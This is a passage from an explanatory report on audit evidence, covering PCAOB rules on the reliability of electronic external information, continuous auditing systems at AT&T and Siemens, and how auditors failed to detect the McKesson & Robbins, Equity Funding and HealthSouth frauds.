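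PwC (2024) noted that a customer's order may arrive as an email attachment, or the company may scan a paper document and throw the original away. The auditor may then have no original to compare the file with, and the company is unlikely to have controls over such files that the auditor can test. PwC said it could not support the change unless the Board amended the paragraph or issued guidance with it.

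The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which oversees the PCAOB, approved the amendments in August 2024. In its *Public Company Accounting Oversight Board; Order Granting Approval of Amendments* (2024), the SEC replied that an original record can itself be electronic. It also understood the rules to let auditors adjust their testing to the risk, but encouraged the PCAOB to issue guidance on this. The PCAOB had issued none by July 2025, and the Center for Audit Quality (2025) asked it to postpone paragraph .10A, but not the other amendments, by a year.

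The PCAOB kept both the date and the wording. But in its *Policy Statement Regarding Implementation of Paragraph .10A of AS 1105, Audit Evidence* (2025), issued that September, the Board promised not to penalise auditors for skipping the separate testing in part (b) in some cases. To qualify, the auditor must conclude that there is "no more than a remote possibility" of a change that would make the information unreliable, based on the risk of misstatement, the importance of the information and the results of other audit work, including the work under part (a).

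The PCAOB staff's *Examples of Evaluating the Reliability of External Information Provided by the Company* (2025) applies the policy to three cases.

| Information | Situation | Testing under part (b) |
|---|---|---|
| Suppliers' invoices as PDFs | Many small expenses, low risk, no related parties, files stored as received | No separate test |
| Cash receipts from a bank's automated feed | Moderate risk, company converts the data for its own system | Compare a selection with bank statements, or test the controls |
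| Income tax rates | Low risk, company types the rates into its system | None beyond the comparison with published rates that the auditor is already making |

In the second case, the auditor uses software to compare all the settled sales with the cash receipts, but may check only a sample of those receipts against bank statements, so sampling risk returns at this earlier stage. The auditor could also compare total receipts with the bank statement total, which would reveal a change in the total but not a changed name.

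The firms were right to complain about the wording, because part (b) contains no exception for low risk. The policy statement solves most of their problem without changing the paragraph. But an auditor who skips the test may be relying on the company's own description of how it stores its files, and a manager who edits invoices is unlikely to disclose it. This is a small concern when there are many small invoices, since someone would have to alter a great many to cause a material error, but it would be serious if a single contract supported a tenth of the year's sales. Paragraph .10A also deals only with changes made by the company, so it does not address documents forged by outsiders.

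### Later changes and the international proposals

In November 2026, the PCAOB's list of current projects, *Standard-Setting, Research, Rulemaking, and Related Activities*, included no plan to reopen paragraph .10A. The Board had left part of the dispute over labels to a 2024 proposal on analytical procedures, but that proposal was not on the list either.

PCAOB staff were planning guidance on the use of "super intelligence", apparently the board's new term for AI, by companies and their auditors. They were also considering guidance on when an error is trivial enough for the auditor to leave out of the total. That threshold matters more when software tests every record, because the software can find thousands of tiny errors that add up to a significant amount.

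The PCAOB's quality-control standard, QC 1000, covers how an audit firm decides whether a tool is suitable, which the 2024 amendments do not. The standard takes effect on 15 December 2026 and includes firms' responsibilities for their technology.

International standards may change too. The IAASB's *Proposed Revisions for Audit Evidence & Risk Response* (2026) would revise ISA 330 on responding to risks, ISA 500 on audit evidence and ISA 520 on analytical procedures. The revisions would redefine audit evidence to suit digital records and strengthen the requirements for evaluating whether information is relevant and reliable. They would also emphasize the purpose of each procedure more and clarify the roles of tests of controls, substantive procedures and analytical procedures. The proposals do not bind auditors yet, and the IAASB is taking comments until 15 December 2026.

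Both bodies chose general principles over rules for particular technologies. Principles should last longer as tools change, but auditors and inspectors may read them differently, as the dispute over paragraph .10A showed. The IAASB proposals come with guidance on using technology. The American and international rules may also move closer together, since the PCAOB's proposed objectives include alignment with international standards (Ho, 2026, *PCAOB unveils draft strategic plan for 2026–2030, seeks public feedback*).

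### How jurors view sampling and full-population testing

When an audit misses a misstatement, investors may sue the auditor, and a US jury may have to decide whether the auditor was negligent. In *The Effects of the Internal Control Opinion*, Barr-Pulliam, Brown-Liburd and Sanderson examined whether the auditor's testing method affects that decision. They recruited 800 jury-eligible people through an online platform and gave them a case in which an audit had failed.

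The researchers varied whether the auditor had sampled transactions or used software to check every revenue transaction against the company's business rules. They also varied whether the auditor had given a clean or an adverse opinion on the company's internal controls. American auditors give this opinion separately from their opinion on the accounts. An adverse opinion means the auditor found at least one serious weakness in the controls.

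Participants judged the auditor more negligent for sampling than for testing everything, but only when the opinion on controls was clean. When the opinion was adverse, they blamed the auditor less and put more of the blame on management and the investor, presumably because the auditor had given a warning.

*Do Audit Data Analytics Influence Juror Perceptions of Audit Quality* (2023), a summary of the research, reports that participants took full-population testing as a sign of a better audit but saw no difference in the level of assurance the audit opinion gave. Audit firms likewise promote data analytics as improving quality while insisting that their audits still give only reasonable assurance.

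These two views are consistent, since a driver can take more care than the law requires without guaranteeing a safe journey. Still, participants gave auditors credit for using the software even though the audit had failed, so auditors have a reason to buy it that depends little on how many errors it finds.

Participants in an online study also see far less evidence than a jury at a trial, where a lawyer could ask what the auditor did with the exceptions. If the software had flagged the false sale and the auditor had cleared it without asking the customer, the audit file would include that decision. That auditor might then do worse in court than one whose random sample had missed the sale.

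## Auditing throughout the year

An annual audit may find an error long after it happened. If the wholesaler pays a supplier twice in January, its auditor may not search for duplicate payments until the following February, and by then the supplier may have closed. Continuous auditing means running automated audit tests at or near the time of the transactions. With the data and the rule in place, the search for duplicate payments could run every night.

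The best-documented systems belong to internal auditors, who work for the company, check its controls and report to its board. Continuous auditing originally had a wider aim. *Continuous auditing* (Alles, Tostes and colleagues, 2006) quotes a 1999 study by the American and Canadian accountants' institutes that describes an independent auditor issuing a series of written reports at the same time as the events they cover, or shortly afterwards. The paper also gives a looser definition that fits most real systems: a process that keeps testing transactions and controls against the auditor's criteria and picks out exceptions to investigate.

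### Continuous auditing and continuous monitoring

A company's managers can run the same tests for their own purposes. *Continuous Auditing and Monitoring* (2025), a guide from the Institute of Internal Auditors, calls this continuous monitoring. Business managers and departments such as compliance are responsible for it, while internal auditors are responsible for continuous auditing.

An example of monitoring is a nightly list that shows the wholesaler's purchasing manager which invoices are priced above the order, so that staff can dispute them before payment. The internal auditors might run the same rule to find out how often suppliers overcharge and whether anyone disputes the invoices. They should also test the manager's monitoring, for example by checking that the list covers every warehouse and that nobody has raised the permitted price difference from 2 to 10 per cent. The IIA wants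 internal auditors to do both. They can audit continuously even if managers monitor nothing, but then nobody else may notice the errors.

### Audit code inside the company's programs

One way to audit continuously is to build the tests into the company's own software. Groomer and Murthy demonstrated this in *Continuous Auditing of Database Applications* (2018, first published in 1989), using embedded audit modules, which are sections of code inside the programs that process transactions. They used a relational database, which stores records in linked tables, and added an interface that let the auditor read what the modules captured.

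At the wholesaler, a clerk might enter a sale at a 60 per cent discount. The sales program passes the record to the audit module, which checks the discount against a limit of 50 per cent. Because the discount is over the limit, the module copies the record, with the time and the clerk's name, into a table reserved for the auditors. AccountingTools' *Embedded audit module definition* describes a module with the same discount limit. That module also picks out orders placed outside business hours and sales to high-risk customers, and sends them to internal audit.

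The module monitors each transaction as it happens. If the clerk enters a false sale at 9:00 to meet a target and deletes it at 9:10, the module can keep a copy, but a report printed that evening may not show the sale.

But the extra code can slow down the company's system, and a software update can break the code. The company's programmers can also change it. A programmer who wanted to hide a sale could raise the limit to 70 per cent, and the auditors would see an empty table, just as they would if all the sales were normal. To guard against this, the auditors could compare the code with an approved copy or enter a test sale that should trigger the alarm.

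### Reading copies of reports at AT&T

Auditors can instead leave the company's programs alone and analyse copies of their output on a separate computer. AT&T Bell Laboratories built such a system for the telephone company's internal auditors between 1986 and 1991. *The Continuous Audit of Online Systems* (Vasarhelyi and Halper, 2018) first described it in 1991, and *CPAS/CCM experiences* (Vasarhelyi, 1996) explains more fully how it worked.

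AT&T's billing ran on mainframe computers, which already produced daily reports for managers. The developers' only change to the billing system was to add an instruction to send copies of certain reports to the auditors. The auditors' software extracted figures from the reports and put them in a database. An auditor saw a flowchart of the billing system on the screen and could open any part to see its figures and alarms.

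Some rules compared a single figure with a standard, such as the number of bills held back because of serious errors in the data. Others used the expected relationship between figures at different stages. In one of Vasarhelyi's examples, local telephone companies send AT&T call records on magnetic tape. Every 2.3 tapes make up one dataset, each dataset contains 130,000 calls, and the average call costs $0.71. A tape should therefore hold about 56,500 calls worth $40,100. If 47 per cent of the calls get a 25 per cent discount, AT&T should bill about $35,400 per tape, or $7.1 million for 200 tapes. If the bills came to only $6 million, calls might have been lost between the arrival of the tapes and the printing of the bills.

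Setting the alarm limits was harder. *The coming age of continuous monitoring and auditing* (Vasarhelyi, 2011) reproduces a screen from the system showing the percentage of accounts billed successfully on 13 days in March and April 1989. The figure was between 95 and 100 per cent on ten days, and 85, 67 and 23 per cent on the other three. The screen gives a mean of 89 per cent and a standard deviation of 22 percentage points. An alarm set three standard deviations below that mean would sound only below about 23.5 per cent, so it would barely catch the worst day and would miss the other two bad days. A limit calculated from the ten normal days alone would be about 94 per cent and would catch all three. To set a useful limit, the auditor therefore has to know which days were normal.

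Vasarhelyi recommended four levels of alarm, so that auditors did not have to deal with every small problem.

| Alarm | What it concerns | Who should act |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | A fault in the auditing system itself | Those who run the system |
| Low-level operational | A routine problem in billing | Operating managers |
| Higher-level | A problem that calls for an audit of the exception | The auditor |
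| High-level | A serious crisis | Auditors and top management |

The developers tried the system on two very large financial systems. They expected to learn the rules from a few experts, but had to piece them together from manuals, flowcharts, managers and auditors. Vasarhelyi admits that there was "very little validation" of the rules they built in. He also expected the system to cost more to start up than a traditional audit. Some auditors disliked the idea because they were used to working from a few days of data.

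A separate system is harder for the company's programmers to tamper with, but it can analyse only what it receives, so its results can be wrong if someone alters a report before the copy is sent. It can also miss brief changes. If an employee switches off a payment limit at 10:00 and restores it at noon, a nightly check will reveal the change only if the company's system logs it and the auditors read the log.

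### The Siemens pilot

*Continuous Monitoring of Business Process Controls* (Alles, Brennan and colleagues, 2018; first published in 2006) describes a system that Siemens tested in the internal IT audit department of its American business. The audit software ran independently of Siemens' business software and had read-only access to it, so the auditors could inspect the controls but not change them.

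*Continuous IT System Auditing* (Walker, 2015), a master's thesis that draws on the project's publications, reports that each site audit took almost 70 person-days and that Siemens could audit a site only once every two years. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 required more, and the department wanted to automate so that it could comply without hiring more staff.

The team divided the steps in the existing audit programme into those it could write as exact rules and those that needed judgement. For a hypothetical step such as "check that payments above $10,000 require a second person's approval", the software can read the setting every day and raise an alarm if it changes. An auditor would still have to assess whether the approvers understand their duties, because no setting records that.

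Estimates of how much the team could automate vary.

| Source | Share that could be automated |
|---|---|
| First estimate, reported by Walker | 25% of the audit process |
| Later finding, reported by Walker | 68% of audit actions |
| Pilot results, reported by Walker | 50% of controls with little or no change, and about another 25% after redesign |
| Vasarhelyi's lessons from the Siemens projects | 20–40% of controls by fixed rules, and perhaps another 20–40% after conversion |

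The low figures mostly describe the audit as it stood, and the high ones include steps that the team would have to rewrite. Read this way, the estimates are roughly consistent. Fixed rules could cover a quarter to a half of the work at first, and perhaps two-thirds or three-quarters after a redesign. Alles, Brennan and colleagues concluded that people greatly underestimate how much audit work can become formal rules. They built the system themselves, though, and no outside team seems to have repeated the exercise.

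The remaining steps were hard to automate, some because they needed an auditor's judgement and others because the controls happen outside the computer. Compact's *Continuous control monitoring* (2022) gives the example of a rule that the chief executive and the finance chief must sign a document in the same room. Vasarhelyi also found business software such as Siemens' "very opaque", which makes it hard to work out what to read. Walker says some manual steps might become unnecessary, because daily automated checks would supply stronger evidence than an occasional visit.

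Automating 68 per cent of the steps may provide less than 68 per cent of the assurance, because the easiest steps to automate may not cover the greatest risks. In 2008 ThinkAdvisor's *Raising Red Flags* reported that Siemens, facing corruption charges, was working with the software company ACL to monitor transactions on a massive scale. A daily check that each payment had two approvals would not have shown whether the payment was a bribe.

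The financial case was also optimistic. Walker calculates that a $1 million system with 68 per cent automation would save $53.4 million in the first year and $271 million over five years. Those figures imply that Siemens spent $80 million a year on compliance, that labour costs would fall by the full 68 per cent, and that the system would cost nothing to maintain. They also leave out the time that staff would spend on alarms.

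### Earlier detection, deterrence and alarms

Continuous auditing helps most with errors that repeat. Suppose a fault makes the wholesaler pay one supplier $2,000 too much every week. If auditors visit every two years and the fault starts at a random time, it will run for a year on average and cost $104,000. A nightly test would limit the loss to one payment if it could detect the fault, but running a test more often does not increase the range of faults it can detect.

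Frequent tests may also deter people from cheating. Vasarhelyi reported that the Brazilian bank Unibanco used 25 automated procedures to monitor over 5 million customer accounts every day, and that the bank listed deterrence among the system's aims. He gave no figures for misconduct before and after the system was introduced. Deterrence is plausible when staff know that someone is watching but not exactly what triggers an alarm. A manager who knows that purchases above $1,000 need approval can split a $3,000 order into four to avoid approval. Bowles similarly complained in 1951 that auditors who always tested April and August were predictable.

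A small false-alarm rate matters more when tests run daily. If every procedure ran on every account at the bank, one false alarm per million checks would produce 125 a day. An uncorrected error can also raise the same alarm each night. *How active learning and process mining can act as Continuous Auditing catalyst* warns that so many alarms can incapacitate an internal audit department. At Siemens, the team arranged alarms in a hierarchy and sent them to different people according to their roles. This spreads the work, but someone still has to check that the managers who receive alarms act on them.

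Auditors also have to spend time revising the rules, because new products, discounts and suppliers change what normal transactions look like. AEP, an American electricity company, therefore uses continuous auditing for low-risk areas. Its audit chief told CFO, a magazine for finance executives, that he had a staff of eight and would rather have one of them study a new risk than repeat an old audit of supplier payments. This is a sensible use of the method, since fixed rules usually suit routine payments better than new risks. Even so, AEP's programme had little success in its first three years.

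### When the auditor becomes part of the control

Suppose the wholesaler's external auditor runs a nightly search for duplicate invoices and sends the results to the purchasing manager, who cancels the payments. After a few months, the purchasing staff stop looking for duplicates themselves. At year-end, the auditor has to judge whether the company's payment controls worked, but the main control is now his own search.

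The auditor would in effect be auditing himself, like the Victorian auditors who wrote up a client's ledgers and then signed the accounts. If the company's own controls missed 40 duplicate payments and his search stopped 38 of them, he might wrongly conclude that the controls worked 95 per cent of the time.

Some designs make this problem worse. Vasarhelyi proposed involving auditors in corporate controls "from cradle-to-grave", including their design, operation and modification. An auditor who helped choose a limit would find it awkward to report that the limit was wrong. By 2011 he was arguing that independence needed a new definition, but the problem could also be a reason to keep the old one and restrict what auditors do.

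The objection is weaker for internal auditors, who are already part of the company, but it still applies. A board relies on them to criticise managers' controls, and they can lose their detachment from controls they run. Alles, Tostes and colleagues therefore go too far when they say that internal audit faces no independence issues with the firm. One way to keep that detachment is to hand a useful test over to managers once it works, and then audit how they use it. The purchasing manager would run the nightly search, and the auditors would occasionally plant a known duplicate to see whether anybody stopped it.

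### How many companies use it

The most widely quoted adoption figures are twenty years old. A PricewaterhouseCoopers survey in June 2006 found that 50 per cent of American companies used continuous auditing techniques, according to Alles, Tostes and colleagues. *Continuous Assurance and the Use of Technology for Business Compliance* compares this with 35 per cent in 2005, but the earlier figure includes companies that were only planning to start, so the growth is uncertain. It also reports a 2006 survey by the Institute of Internal Auditors and ACL that found 36 per cent.

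These surveys used a loose definition. In the PricewaterhouseCoopers survey, 41 per cent of respondents described their continuous processes as entirely manual, and only 3 per cent as fully automated. If those shares apply to the half of companies that used the techniques, about 30 per cent of all companies had some automation and 1.5 per cent had full automation.

Later evidence mainly concerns the difficulty of getting started. *The Messy Matters of Continuous Assurance*, a study of six Australian organisations, found the work "multifaceted and messy". The IIA's 2025 guide shows that the profession still promotes auditing throughout the year, and now expects artificial intelligence to help by reading contracts and emails as well as payments. But the guide does not show how many companies follow it. The PCAOB found that external auditors used data analysis mainly to identify risks, which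 suggests that few had gone as far as auditing all year.

### Why the external opinion is still annual

External auditors can run some tests during the year, but they still give their main opinion on a full year's accounts. The law requires that opinion, so companies have to pay for it. Monthly or daily opinions would need willing buyers. *Feasibility and Economics of Continuous Assurance* (Alles, Kogan and Vasarhelyi, 2018) argues that the spread of continuous assurance will depend on demand, and that providing assurance continuously may be neither cost-effective nor necessary. The paper also identifies unsolved problems in how to pay for continuous assurance and keep the auditors independent.

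Repeating the tests that software cannot do would take a lot of work. The wholesaler's auditor needed 100 selections to limit the overstatement of a $10 million balance to $300,000. He would need 1,200 selections a year to offer the same assurance every month. If readers judged each month's accounts by that month's profit, he might have to reduce the limit to $25,000, a twelfth of the original. He would then need about 1,200 selections every month, and many of them would involve writing to a customer or searching for a delivery note.

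Some evidence also takes time to appear. If a customer owes the wholesaler $40,000 on 31 December and pays in February, the payment is good evidence that the debt was real and the customer could pay. An auditor who signs in March can use that evidence, while one who had to give an opinion on the night of 31 December would have only the company's records and an estimate of who would pay.

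## Frauds that passed the auditors' tests

When a customer pays after the year end, the auditor usually has good evidence that the debt was real. The auditors of McKesson & Robbins, an American drug company, found many such payments in their audit for 1937, but managers had invented both the sales and the payments.

Sampling risk explains a missed fraud only if chance kept the false records out of the auditor's sample. If the auditor examined false records and accepted them, the cause was nonsampling risk, and testing a larger sample the same way would not have exposed the fraud.

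### McKesson & Robbins

At the end of 1937 the company's balance sheet showed $44.3 million of stock and $25.8 million owed by customers. About $10 million of the stock and $9 million of the customer debts did not exist, according to the American Institute of Accountants (1939), which summarised the SEC's hearings on the case. In *Case 1*, Henselmann and Hofmann put the false items at more than a fifth of reported assets.

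The false dealings were in crude drugs. On paper, the company bought the drugs from five suppliers in Canada, which stored them until the company sold them abroad. An agent, W. W. Smith & Co., handled the sales, and a Canadian firm, Manning & Company, collected the customers' payments and paid the suppliers. All seven firms were shells. The president, the assistant treasurer and the head of the stock department allegedly ran the scheme. They were brothers using assumed names, and a fourth brother helped from outside the company.

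The auditors tested these dealings in several ways.

| What the auditors did | Why the test passed |
|---|---|
| Compared the stock lists with the company's stock records | Staff had entered the false purchases and sales in those records |
| Compared stock prices with purchase invoices and trade journals | The invoices were false, and a correct price does not show that the goods exist |
| Obtained letters from the suppliers stating how much stock they held | The letters came straight to the auditors' offices but were forged |
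| Compared customers' debts with sales invoices and shipping papers | The papers were false or forged |
| Looked for payments after the year end | Manning & Company's statements were forged |

The audit took 21,000 hours, but the auditors did not write to any customers to ask whether they owed the money. The president had asked them not to, and they agreed it was unnecessary because the foreign customers seemed to pay promptly and W. W. Smith & Co. had guaranteed the company against losses of up to $900,000. Even if genuine, the guarantee would have covered only a tenth of the false debts. The foreign drug business had no bad debts and had given customers no allowances, although its books showed more than 700 unpaid balances. The auditors took this as a sign of health, but it could equally have made them ask whether the customers were real.

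The auditors relied partly on certificates signed by company officials to establish the quantity of stock, much as the auditors of the Kingston cotton mill had done in the 1890s.

By value, about 35 per cent of the customers' debts and 23 per cent of the stock were false. A random sample of 20 individual dollars from each balance would have missed all the false debts about once in 5,000 tries and all the false stock about once in 170, so bad luck cannot explain why the auditors missed the fraud. They did examine false records, but the documents agreed with one another. A modern three-way match of every order, delivery and invoice would probably have passed them too.

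Evidence from outside the paperwork would have been more useful. Until the end of 1934, the company's books placed the crude drugs at its own premises in Bridgeport, Connecticut, where the auditors could have counted them. A count would have revealed any stock already missing. Writing to the customers was less certain to work, since the conspirators had already forged letters from suppliers. But they would have had to intercept and answer letters to many customers instead of five suppliers, and missing even one could have exposed them.

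The profession changed its procedures within a year. *Extensions of Auditing Procedure* (1939), which the Institute approved at its annual meeting that September, covered the examination of both stock and receivables. Attending the stock count and obtaining confirmation from customers became standard practice. (Confirmation is evidence that the auditor obtains directly from an outside party, such as a customer or a bank.)

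### Equity Funding

Equity Funding Corporation of America sold mutual fund shares and life insurance as a package. A customer might buy $1,000 of shares, use them as security for a $400 loan from the company, and spend the loan on the first year's insurance premium. The company recorded the loan as an asset. When it went bankrupt in April 1973, it had $143.4 million of false or inflated assets, according to the AICPA's *Report of the Special Committee on Equity Funding* (1975).

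The largest false asset was the customers' loans. Staff inflated the total in the general ledger with journal entries but invented few individual loans to support it. At the end of 1972, $61 million of the recorded loans, or 61 per cent, did not exist.

When the auditors asked for a list of the loans, staff used a computer to print the genuine loans repeatedly until the list reached the false total. To hide the repeats, they left out the borrowers' names and the first two digits of each five-digit loan number. An auditor who picked any line could then see a real loan file with a signed promissory note.

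A larger sample would have helped here only by making the auditor more likely to pick the same loan twice. Suppose the list had 10,000 lines and contained 4,000 genuine loans, half of them printed twice and half three times. A random sample of 50 lines would include a repeated loan about 18 per cent of the time, and a sample of 200 would do so about 96 per cent of the time. When a loan did come up twice, the staff looked for another loan with the same balance and the same last three digits and produced that file instead, or they forged one.

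If the auditors wanted to confirm a repeated loan with its borrower, staff addressed the letter to a colleague or friend, who replied that the balance was correct.

Testing every record would have exposed this part of the fraud easily. The auditor could have added up the individual loan accounts and found that they fell far short of the ledger, or searched a full list for repeated loan numbers. He would have had to insist on complete numbers and prepare the list himself. The AICPA's committee thought auditors could have found the fraud by hand, without knowledge of computer auditing.

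### Forging insurance policies on request

Equity Funding's insurance subsidiary also invented policies. At the end of 1972 it reported $3.2 billion of life insurance in force, of which about $2.1 billion was fictitious. It passed nearly all the false policies on to other insurers, known as reinsurers, which paid it for the right to future premiums.

For a policy with a $100 annual premium, the subsidiary received about $80 in cash in the first year. From the second year it had to pay the premium to the reinsurer, but no customer was paying the subsidiary, so it invented more policies to raise the money. If it started with 100 false policies and none lapsed, it would owe $10,000 in the second year and need 125 new ones. In the third year it would owe $22,500 on all 225 and need another 281. The number of false policies would more than double every year.

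When the auditors selected a false policy to test, staff forged the application, the medical report and the policy, or showed them the papers of a real policy that had ended. Again, the sampling had worked, because it picked out false policies, but the auditors accepted them.

Normally an auditor could trace a policy to the customer's premium payment. Here the customers dealt with a sister company, which settled with the insurer in lump sums, so the insurer's books showed no individual payments. The auditor needed both companies' records, which the conspirators had not made agree in either the kinds of transaction or the amounts. Software that compared every policy with the sister company's loan and billing records would have found an enormous number of exceptions, and tracing a modest sample through both sets of records would probably have revealed many too.

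Because the two companies' accounts with each other did not balance, the conspirators covered the gap with invented investments. In 1972 these included $24 million of bonds that an American bank supposedly held for the insurer. The conspirators rented an office in Chicago under a name close to the bank's and posted letters to it so that the local postmen would learn to deliver there. When the auditors wanted the bank to confirm the bonds, company staff addressed the request to the false office and gave it to the auditors to post. An Equity Funding officer went to Chicago to intercept it. When it did not arrive for days, the conspirators feared that the post office had taken it to the real bank, but the auditors had forgotten to post it. After it arrived, the officer apparently signed it and sent it back.

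The auditors could have prevented this by looking up the bank's address themselves, a step the AICPA's committee described as already customary in confirmation. Testing more bonds would not have helped, because the same false office would have confirmed them all.

The committee concluded that customary procedures, properly applied, would have given reasonable assurance of detecting the fraud. It made exceptions for debts owed by companies in Panama and Liechtenstein that Equity Funding secretly controlled, and for an investment supposedly held by one of Equity Funding's own banks. These items came to $23.8 million, about a sixth of the false assets. The committee did not investigate what the auditors had done. In May 1975, a few months after the committee finished its report, a federal jury convicted three accountants involved with the company.

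### HealthSouth

HealthSouth, a chain of American hospitals and clinics, hid false assets by keeping them below the size that its auditors examined. The SEC's *Complaint for Injunctive and Other Relief*, filed in 2003, alleged that the company had overstated its earnings by at least $1.4 billion since 1999 to match Wall Street analysts' forecasts. The SEC later put the overstatement of revenue between 1996 and 2002 at more than $2.6 billion. Accounting Today's *HealthSouth Report Finds $2.7B in Fraudulent Accounting Entries* reported that the company's own investigators found over $2.7 billion of false or unsupported entries.

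The SEC alleged that Richard Scrushy, the chief executive, told staff to "fix" any shortfall in earnings. A criminal court acquitted him of the accounting-fraud charges in 2005, according to CFO, but a final judgment in the SEC's civil case ordered him to pay $81 million. Fifteen other former officials pleaded guilty.

HealthSouth's accountants inflated revenue by understating the contractual adjustment. American clinics often bill more than an insurer will pay, and HealthSouth deducted this adjustment, an estimate of the difference, from its revenue. If a clinic billed $1,000 and expected to receive $600, the adjustment was $400. By reducing it to $300, the accountants could raise revenue by $100 without creating an invoice. Because the adjustment was an estimate, auditors also had few documents to check it against.

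False revenue needed a matching entry on the balance sheet, so the accountants often added the same amount to the property and equipment of individual clinics. By September 2002 the company had overstated its property by about $800 million, or 10 per cent of total reported assets.

HealthSouth's accountants knew that its auditors, from Ernst & Young, questioned additions to a clinic's property only above a certain amount. The accountants kept each clinic's false addition below that limit and varied the amounts to avoid suspicion. If the limit were $50,000, for example, false additions averaging $49,000 at each of 1,800 clinics every quarter would total about $350 million a year. The SEC alleged that HealthSouth overstated its earnings by $365 million to $425 million in each year from 1999 to 2001.

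The SEC did not give the actual limit. EBSCO's encyclopedia entry *HealthSouth scandal* describes thousands of false items, most of them kept below $5,000 because auditors rarely checked assets that small. These figures are hard to reconcile with the SEC's total of $800 million, which would take 160,000 items at $5,000 each. Either the company added far more than a few thousand items, or larger items made up most of the money.

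The auditors could have closed this gap by drawing random items from below the limit. Examining many more items above it would have found nothing. False property made up 10 per cent of all the company's assets, so it must have made up at least 10 per cent of the reported property. An auditor who drew 30 dollars at random from the property accounts would have selected at least one false item at least 96 per cent of the time.

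Selecting a false item would still not have been enough to expose the fraud, because staff falsified the supporting documents. In the audit for 2000, the auditors questioned a false addition at one clinic. The company's accountants took an invoice for a real asset of about the same price at another clinic, altered it to name the clinic in question, and gave it to the auditors. On other occasions, when the auditors asked for a clinic's list of assets, staff replaced the false line, which usually read "AP Summary", with the name of a specific but nonexistent asset and reprinted the list.

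An auditor could have caught both tricks by checking the clinic for the asset, or by asking the supplier for its copy of the invoice. The PCAOB's recent rule on electronic information that a company receives from outside sources is aimed at alterations like the one to the invoice.

### Whether software would have caught HealthSouth

Software could have tested additions of every size, so the limit would not have protected the accountants. But if it had only compared the ledger with the invoices, it would have passed the altered invoice, because the two agreed.

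Journal-entry tests had a better chance of detecting the fraud at HealthSouth. *Wade Tucker and Wendell Cook Testamentary Trust v. Ernst & Young, LLP* (Justice Main, 2014) quotes the findings of arbitrators who heard a claim against Ernst & Young. They found that HealthSouth officials had made hundreds of fraudulent journal entries and designed computer programs to spread the amounts over more than 1,800 facilities. An auditor can read a few hundred entries if he can pick them out from the rest. The auditors could have done this by comparing the contractual adjustment each clinic submitted with the figure in the company's accounts and, where the two differed, asking who had changed it and why.

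At a House Energy and Commerce Committee hearing, published as *The Financial Collapse of HealthSouth* (2004), Representative Diana DeGette said that Ernst & Young had failed to notice dozens of unusual entries that head office used to change the clinics' figures.

The accountants moved each amount through several intermediate accounts before it reached property, to hinder anyone who followed the entries. A program that looked for rare pairs of accounts might therefore have found none. The auditors would also have needed to copy the data from the company's systems themselves, because staff who could reprint a list of assets could presumably edit a file of journal entries.

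### Warnings about HealthSouth

Ernst & Young received at least two warnings. In November 1998 an anonymous shareholder sent the firm a memo alleging bookkeeping violations. According to *CFO*, HealthSouth's top lawyer reportedly assured the auditors that the company would investigate, but a congressional committee found no record that it had. The committee said that "no one appears to have listened", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Panel Cites Warnings on HealthSouth*. A HealthSouth employee, Michael Vines, also contacted the firm to allege fraud.

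The auditors had evidently followed up on the memo, since they had the lawyer's assurance. But they left the inquiry to the company that the shareholder had accused. They could have tested a few of the accounts named in the memo against evidence from outside the company, at little cost compared with the rest of the audit.

Ernst & Young blamed a "calculated plan to deceive the external auditors", and former HealthSouth executives testified about how far they had gone to hide the fraud. According to CFO, Scrushy's lawyers pointed out that several of these executives had once worked for Ernst & Young and knew how to avoid its auditors' notice. This may explain how HealthSouth knew the limit. A fixed limit is also harder to defend because a firm's former staff often go to work for its clients.

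### Sorting the causes

The table classifies what went wrong in the three cases. Most of the causes appear together because people who invent a record usually also need to forge support for it.

| Cause | McKesson & Robbins | Equity Funding | HealthSouth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unlucky sample | Very unlikely | Very unlikely | Very unlikely if the auditors sampled small items at random |
| Predictable threshold | None reported | None reported | False additions kept below the auditors' limit |
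| Records invented or missing | Invented purchases, sales and stock | Repeated loans, invented policies, an unrecorded debt | Invented property |
| Forged support | Invoices, shipping papers, suppliers' letters | Policy files, bond papers, replies to confirmation letters | Altered invoice, reprinted lists of assets |
| Warning signs not pursued | No bad debts, president opposed letters to customers | Weak controls, loan list without names | Shareholder's memo, employee's allegations |

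Equity Funding received a loan of about $9.1 million in 1969 but recorded the money as a reduction in customers' loans, so the debt did not appear in its accounts. It came to light when the lender asked why it was missing. Auditors could not have found it by testing recorded debts, even with a program that read every one. An auditor who knew that the lender existed might have found the debt by asking it to confirm all its dealings with the company.

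A threshold like HealthSouth's falls between sampling risk and nonsampling risk. As in a sampling failure, the auditors missed small false items because they didn't examine them, but chance played no part. The accountants knew which items the auditors would skip, so the probability of missing a false one could be close to 100 per cent, whatever the calculations in the audit file implied. This is best counted as a failure of method. The auditors could have fixed it without examining more items, by moving some of their effort from large items to randomly chosen small ones.

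Chance is an even weaker explanation when a fraud lasts for years. HealthSouth's investigators found that the fraud there had lasted nearly seven years. If the auditors had drawn a new random sample each year, and each sample had a 50 per cent chance of missing the fraud, the chance of all seven missing it would have been less than 1 per cent.

The official accounts of these cases do not give enough information to calculate the sampling risk that the auditors took. The American Institute's summary gives the hours that the McKesson auditors worked but not the size of their samples. The AICPA's committee left it to others to judge the conduct of Equity Funding's auditors, and HealthSouth's investigators said that assessing Ernst & Young was beyond their scope. The argument that the auditors did not miss these frauds by chance rests on the size of the frauds and on evidence that the auditors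 examined some false items and accepted them.

The three cases are also weak evidence about small frauds, because official bodies investigate companies that collapse, and false records usually make up a large share of the total at such companies. If a clerk hides 20 false invoices among 100,000, a random sample will probably miss them, and no official body will investigate. Many small frauds may therefore escape detection by chance, even though chance explains none of these three large ones.

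Hindsight affects the last row of the table most. An honest exporter with a guarantee might also have no bad debts, and a large company's auditor may receive many groundless complaints. The fair test of a warning is how much work it would have taken to check. Writing to a few dozen customers would have taken the McKesson auditors very little time compared with the 21,000 hours they spent on the audit.

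### The profession's defence

Accountants have long replied that an audit is not designed to find every fraud. The auditing standard in force when Equity Funding collapsed stated that the ordinary audit "cannot be relied upon" to disclose theft by employees or deliberate misstatement by managers. Under that standard, auditors were responsible for missing a fraud only if they had clearly failed to follow auditing standards.

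The AICPA's committee gave the fullest argument for this position. Auditors are not experts in handwriting or forged documents. If a customer or a bank joins the fraud, it may give the auditor a false answer. No procedure short of asking every possible lender can prove that a company has recorded all its debts.

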